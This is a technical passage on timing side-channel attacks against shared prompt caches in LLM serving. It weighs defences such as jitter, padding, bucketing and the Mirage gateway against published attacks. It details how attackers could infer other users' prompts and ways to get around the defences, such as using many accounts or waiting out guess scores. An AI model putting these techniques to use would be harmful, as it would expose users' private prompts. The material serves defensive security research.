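### What users with separate caches still share

Salts separate users' cache keys, but not the memory that holds the entries. vLLM keeps all users' entries in one pool and evicts the least recently used first. *Preserving Admission Responsibility in Multi-Tenant Large Language Model Prefix Caches* (2026) notes that cached blocks compete for this limited space. An attacker could therefore fill the cache with their own prompts, wait, and check which ones are now slow, much like Prime+Probe on a CPU cache. This would reveal how much other users had sent, but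 not what they wrote. A fixed memory allowance for each user would prevent this attack but leave space idle whenever some users were inactive.

Users also share the GPU and its queue, so a hit on Alice's own earlier prompt still speeds up the requests behind hers. Researchers have detected hits this way on laboratory servers, so Sun and Xiao tested whether customers of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini services could detect the work done for another request. They sent a request containing either a very long prompt or one of only 64 tokens, and tried to tell which it was by using other requests sent just before and after it.

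An attacker could easily infer the answer from the request's own TTFT, but not from the timing of the other requests, which showed nothing beyond measurement noise. In Sun and Xiao's main results, an attacker timing the request sent just afterwards would be right less than 52% of the time, even at the upper end of the statistical uncertainty, compared with 50% for guessing. These services probably spread their traffic over so many machines that one request hardly affects another. The result covers only the models and routes tested, and a company running a single server for its staff could still have the problem.

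Separate caches also don't hide the size and timing of messages on the network. A user's own cache hits still shorten the wait for the first token, so an observer who sees a long message get an unusually quick reply could infer that the user, or someone in the same group, had recently sent much of the same text.

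## Adding delay: random jitter and time padding

A server can also delay its replies, without changing its computation, so that their timing reveals less about that computation. It can add a random delay to each reply (jitter) or hold each reply until a chosen moment (time padding).

### How many measurements defeat jitter

Jitter does not change the average difference between a cache hit and a miss, so an attacker can recover that difference by averaging. Let D be the gap between the two mean times and s the standard deviation of a single measurement, including the jitter. An attacker who knows both means averages n measurements and compares the result with a threshold halfway between them. The average has a standard deviation of s/√n, and it misleads the attacker only if it is off by more than D/2 in the wrong direction. For normally distributed noise, this happens 1% of the time if D/2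 equals z = 2.33 standard deviations. So

D/2 = z × s/√n

n = (2zs / D)²

With a gap of 50 milliseconds and a spread of 20, the formula gives 3.5, so four measurements are enough. If jitter raises the spread tenfold, to 200 milliseconds, the result rises about a hundredfold and the attacker needs 348 measurements.

Kocher gave a similar example in 1996. Suppose an attacker can break a system with 1,000 timings that have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. Adding random delays with a standard deviation of 1 second would raise the number of timings needed to about 10 million. But a delay cannot be negative, so the average delay would have to be several seconds. Kocher thought that few attackers could collect 10 million timings, but noted that cryptographers do not usually consider a security factor of that size adequate.

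The distribution of the jitter matters as well as its size. A delay chosen uniformly between 0 and 693 milliseconds has a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds, but the attacker can identify a hit without averaging. If nothing else varies, every miss takes at least a fixed minimum time, so a single faster reply proves that the guess was a hit. With a gap of 50 milliseconds between hits and misses, about 7% of hits arrive that early. The attacker has a 99% chance of seeing one within 62 measurements, compared with the 348 needed for averaging.

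### When averaging does not work

The usual objection to jitter, that it only slows an attacker down, applies when the delays are independent, the attacker can repeat a measurement, and nothing limits the number of requests.

Jitter is normally independent from one reply to the next because the server draws a new delay each time. A server could instead compute the delay from the prompt and a secret key, so that repeating a prompt always gave the same delay. Averaging repeats of the same prompt would then not reduce the jitter, but the attacker could change the end of the prompt to get a new delay while still testing the same beginning. Natural noise often affects consecutive replies together because a busy period slows many in a row. An attacker can exploit this by sending a control prompt with each guess and subtracting the shared delay, much as Song and colleagues did.

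Repetition is a bigger problem for an attacker probing a shared prompt cache, because the first probe puts the guess into the cache. Yan and Zhang tested an attacker who sent a guess, waited, and timed the same guess again. The attacker scored 0.50 at telling right guesses from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.975 only when the researchers removed the attacker's entries and kept the victim's, which an ordinary customer cannot do.

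With only one measurement, an attacker looking for a 50-millisecond difference guesses correctly 89% of the time when the timings have a spread of 20 milliseconds, but only 55% of the time when the spread is 200. Jitter can therefore hide a short match, but not a hit on a 12,000-token document, which saves more than 5 seconds. It also gives little protection against a network observer, who gets hundreds of gaps between packets from a single streamed answer. In the Whisper Leak tests, randomly timed decoy packets did little to stop attacks based on timing.

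Jitter forces an attacker to send more requests, and rate limits can make those requests take too long. Chu and colleagues list published attacks that need about 113 to 306 requests to recover each token, which takes two to five minutes at 60 requests a minute. If jitter multiplied the number of requests by 100, each token would take three to nine hours, and by then the server would probably have evicted the victim's prompt from its cache. An attacker with 100 accounts could cancel the added delay by splitting the requests among them, unless the operator also limited the accounts' combined requests.

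### Padding replies to fixed times

In the simplest form of time padding, the server holds every reply until the slowest possible one would be ready, so all replies take equally long. This works well for a computation with a known maximum running time, such as a small classifier. But a language model's time to first token depends on the length of the prompt and the load on the server, so a deadline that covers every case would make most users wait far too long. With a shorter deadline, an observer can still tell which replies missed it.

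Bucketing holds each reply until the next of several deadlines. If the deadlines are 100, 200, 400 and 800 milliseconds, the server holds a reply that is ready at 130 milliseconds until 200, and one that is ready at 450 until 800. Users wait less than they would if every reply took 800 milliseconds, but an observer can see which deadline the server used.

A server can also send its output on a schedule. Carlini and Nasr tested a defence that sends streamed text at fixed intervals, and they consider it practical because the gaps between tokens are rarely very long.

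Padding the reply does not hide other signs that the computation has finished. Kocher pointed out that a computer may become more responsive or use less power when the computation ends, and that some operating systems report how much processor time each program has used. On a model server, finishing a prefill frees capacity for another user's request.

### How much padded timing can leak

An observer who sees one of k possible durations learns at most log₂ k bits from each reply, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. With four deadlines, the limit is 2 bits per reply. Terauchi and Antonopoulos show in *A Formal Analysis of Timing Channel Security via Bucketing* that repeated requests can reveal an entire secret even when there are only two durations. In their example, the attacker sends a number i, and the program takes the longer time if bit i of the secret is 1, so an attacker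 can read a 128-bit key with 128 requests.

Bucketing protects some programs much better. For example, if a check of a 128-bit password stops at the first wrong bit and the server adds no padding, an attacker can find the password in about 128 guesses. If the server replies only at the times when the check would have finished 64 or 128 bits, the attacker has to guess more than half of the password correctly before the timing changes, which takes on the order of 2^64 guesses.

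Terauchi and Antonopoulos prove that bucketing is sufficient if the duration does not depend on anything the attacker chooses and the ordinary output is secure by itself. The duration may still depend on the secret, because repeated requests would reveal nothing new. A shared prompt cache fails the first condition, since the attacker's guess determines whether there is a hit. Padding hits to one deadline and misses to another would leave the attack as effective as before.

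In cryptography, blinding makes the durations independent of the attacker's choices. Blinding alone is not enough, however. Backes and Köpf (2008), in *Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks*, found that it slows the leak but that repeated measurements eventually reveal everything. Köpf and Dürmuth (2009), in *A Provably Secure and Efficient Countermeasure against Timing Attacks*, combined it with bucketing and bounded the total leak from n measurements with k possible durations:

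leak ≤ k × log₂(n + 1) bits

Blinding makes the order of the durations uninformative, so the attacker can learn only how often each duration occurred. With n measurements and k possible durations, each count lies between 0 and n, so there are at most (n + 1)^k combinations. For two durations and a million measurements, this bound is about 40 bits. The true limit is about 20 bits, because the two counts must add up to a million and one therefore determines the other. Without blinding, the same measurements could reveal up to a million bits, far more than a typical key contains.

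Köpf and Smith (2010), in *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks*, proved tighter bounds. They also showed that combining blinding with bucketing preserves any public-key system's semantic security, meaning that an encrypted message still reveals nothing useful about its contents.

Predictive mitigation limits the leak without blinding. In *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010) put a program between the server and its users. The program delays outputs to match a predicted schedule, and switches to a slower schedule if an output is not ready in time. An observer learns something from the timing only when a prediction fails.

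For example, suppose every reply leaves 50 milliseconds after its request, and the program doubles this delay whenever a reply is late. If no reply ever takes longer than 1.6 seconds, the delay can double at most five times. Over 1,000 replies, each doubling can happen at one of 1,000 points or not at all, so there are at most 1,001^5 patterns:

leak ≤ 5 × log₂(1,001) ≈ 50 bits

With two deadlines and no blinding, the same 1,000 replies could reveal 1,000 bits. The drawback is that one slow reply slows every later reply. In this version, an attacker could make everyone wait 1.6 seconds by sending one long prompt.

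A bound in bits is also more reassuring for keys than for prompts. An attacker who learns 50 bits of a 256-bit key still has 2^206 possibilities to try. But a prompt may contain a four-digit PIN, which is only about 13 bits, or reveal whether a named person has asked about a disease, which is a single bit.

### Mirage

Yan and Zhang's defence, Mirage, keeps one prompt cache for all users and delays replies only when a user appears to be guessing. It relies on attackers usually having to try many continuations of the same beginning to recover an unknown text.

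1. The operator marks the beginnings of prompts that may lead to private text, or marks everything sent to a particular service.
2. Mirage keeps a score for each marked beginning, separately for each logged-in user. A continuation that it has not seen before adds 1, whether or not it hits the cache. Repeating an old one adds nothing, and the score falls by 0.5% per second.
3. The first new continuation gets a reply at normal speed. Once the score exceeds 1, Mirage delays every reply to that user under that beginning until it is as slow as a cache miss.

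The GPU reuses the cached text, produces the answer, and moves on to other work while the gateway, the software between the serving engine and the users, delays the answer. Mirage stores the scores outside the cache, so an attacker cannot reset them by flooding the server to evict cache entries.

Mirage chooses the delay by estimating how long a miss would take at the current load. It fits a straight line to recent misses (a fixed time plus a time per token), adds an allowance large enough to cover 97% of them, and then raises the total by 20%. Suppose the line predicts 500 milliseconds for a prompt and the allowance is 40 milliseconds. The target is then (500 + 40) × 1.2 = 648 milliseconds. If a hit is ready after 120 milliseconds, the gateway holds it for another 528 milliseconds. Mirage also adds up to 10 milliseconds of jitter.

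The gateway delays every token by the same amount. If it delayed only the first, the tokens produced in the meantime would come out in a burst and reveal the delay. When guesses arrive together, Mirage also collects the replies and releases them in random order, because some attacks, like the one by Wu and colleagues, rely on which reply comes first.

Aiming for the slow end of the range delays users more than imitating a typical miss does. Yan and Zhang tried the faster method, which picks each delay at random from the recent misses. It reduced the average delay from 35 to 10 milliseconds, but a classifier still separated hits from misses with a score of 0.67, compared with 0.53 for the standard version. The misses the attacker causes are slower than average, so some hits still came back too quickly.

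### The minimum number of guesses

Yan and Zhang derive a lower bound on the number of guesses. If a secret contains H bits of uncertainty and each guess can reveal at most C bits, an attacker who wants to be nearly certain of the answer needs at least

k ≥ H / C

A secret with a million equally likely values contains about 20 bits. If each guess reveals only a hit or a miss, C is at most 1, so the attacker needs at least 20 guesses. A real attack may need far more, because a wrong guess at the whole secret rules out only one value in a million. But the exact delay may also reveal how many tokens matched. If the match can have 1,000 possible lengths, one reply could reveal up to 10 bits, and the bound falls to two guesses. This is why Mirage normally allows only one undelayed guess.

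A delayed guess reveals much less. If the attacker gets N undelayed guesses worth at most 1 bit each, and δ is the most that a delayed guess can reveal, the bound becomes

k ≥ N + (H − N) / δ

Yan and Zhang estimate δ at 0.06 from the classifier that scored 0.53. With one undelayed guess and a 20-bit secret, the attacker then needs at least 318 guesses. Some information still leaks, partly because about 3% of real misses take longer than the target, so an unusually slow reply suggests a miss.

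The estimate of 0.06 for δ is probably too low for some models. A stronger classifier, which also used the gaps between tokens, scored up to 0.58 on Llama 3 8B and 0.63 on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. By the same calculation, 0.63 corresponds to a δ of 0.26, which reduces the minimum from 318 guesses to 75. These figures are rough because the theory is based on the classifier's accuracy, and Yan and Zhang used a different score. The true δ could be higher still, since it depends on the best possible classifier, which may outperform the best one tested.

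### Tests against three attacks

Yan and Zhang tested Mirage on 500 invented medical consultations, which combined names from the US census with conditions from a public collection of medical questions. They ran three published attacks on three models. They used the attack by Song and colleagues to search for one token among 467 candidates, and InputSnatch to search for a name and a condition, each among 500 possibilities. The third attack, OptiLeak, used the order in which replies arrived. The table shows how often each attack succeeded without and with Mirage.

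| Attack | Qwen1.5 1.8B | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 6.2% → 0% | 33.4% → 0% | 92.4% → 0.2% |
| InputSnatch | 0% → 0% | 34.2% → 0.4% | 59.4% → 0.4% |
| OptiLeak | 67.6% → 0% | 81.8% → 0% | 68.8% → 0% |

These results are strong, especially because the server handled one request at a time and matched single tokens, which makes attacks easier. In the first two rows, the smallest model's results are little evidence of how well the defence works, because those attacks barely worked on that model even without the defence. Attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time with separate caches, about the same as with Mirage, and at most 2% of the time with SafeKV, which shares only the text it classifies as harmless.

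Mirage is faster than separate caches under heavy load. With Llama 3 8B and up to 16 requests running at once, a server with separate caches reached its limit at about 14 requests per second. When 24 requests per second arrived, a server with Mirage handled about 1.6 times as many as the one with separate caches. The table shows the median time to first token in another test, where 64 users sent prompts with the same sensitive beginning.

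| Defence | 8 requests per second | 16 requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 ms | 542 ms |
| Mirage | 91 ms | 611 ms |
| SafeKV | 88 ms | 1,777 ms |
| Separate caches | 88 ms | 1,858 ms |

At the lower load, the GPU had time to process the shared text again for each user, so separation barely affected performance. At the higher load, the repeated work created a queue.

The factor of 1.6 also depends on how much text users share. Yan and Zhang show that the factor is the amount of work with separation divided by the amount without it. In their test, separation added about 60% to the work. Sun and Xiao found that separating accounts reduced throughput by only 5.5% on a fully loaded cluster, which would put the factor at about 1.06. All of Yan and Zhang's tests used Nvidia A40 GPUs and models with at most 14 billion parameters, each on a single GPU.

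### Early guesses and patient attackers

By default, Mirage does not delay a user's first guess. This matters a great deal if the attacker already has a good idea of the secret, though little if the secret is a random number. Someone checking whether a law firm has uploaded a particular contract, for example, needs only one guess. An operator can set Mirage to delay the first request too, but then everyone whose prompt starts with a marked beginning loses the faster reply. On Llama 3 8B, a harmless first request took 150 milliseconds with the standard setting and 417 with the stricter one.

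Separate scores for each user also let an attacker make one undelayed guess per account. Mirage puts all anonymous traffic under one score, but an attacker with 100 logged-in accounts could still make 100 undelayed guesses. A single score for everybody would prevent this but would slow down ordinary users. When Yan and Zhang tried it with many users asking different questions, Mirage delayed 93% of harmless requests, raising the typical wait from 25 to 87 milliseconds. Separate scores reduced that share to zero, but only in a simulation.

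The published scoring rule may also slow down long chats. Each new message creates a new continuation, so a second message under a marked beginning raises the score above 1. From then on, Mirage would delay replies to the user even when the cached text came from their own earlier messages. Separate caches avoid this problem because users still benefit from their own history. Yan and Zhang report no test with long chats.

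An attacker could wait between guesses for the score to fall. In a test under the conditions most favourable to the attacker, this approach found the right candidate 76.5% of the time, compared with about 0.5% by chance. The test reset the score to zero before every guess, kept the victim's prompt in the cache throughout, and stopped the attacker's own guesses from affecting the result. Yan and Zhang consider this scenario unrealistic because a busy server would evict the victim's prompt during the wait. Their argument is weaker for services that keep cached prompts for up to 24 hours.

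Mirage is not designed to hide the size of messages or the length of answers. It may also fail to stop the indirect leak that Kocher described, because a cache hit still frees the GPU sooner than a miss. An attacker could send a guess followed by an unrelated request and time only the second reply, which Mirage would not delay. Sun and Xiao got this kind of probe to work only on a quiet laboratory server, and Yan and Zhang did not test Mirage against it.

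### Whether padding defeats the purpose of caching

Chu and colleagues object that padding gives up most of the benefit of a prompt cache. They cite earlier work in which caching reduced the time to first token by up to 73%. To hide a hit completely, the server has to make it as slow as an unusually slow miss, so the user may wait longer than with no cache. Jitter large enough to hide the difference between hits and misses causes similar delays.

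This is a convincing objection to padding every reply, at least for users who care about speed. Mirage avoids much of the delay by slowing only suspicious requests. Yan and Zhang also reply that padding gives up the waiting time saved by caching, but not the computation. On a busy server, the saved computation shortens the queue for everyone. This is why users in the test with 16 requests per second waited about a third as long with Mirage as with separate caches, even though Mirage delayed replies. On a lightly loaded server, the saved computation doesn't make anyone's reply faster, though the operator may still use less electricity.

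The operator must also keep the saving out of the customer's bill and usage data. A count of cached tokens there would reveal a hit on another customer's text, no matter how long the server delayed the reply.
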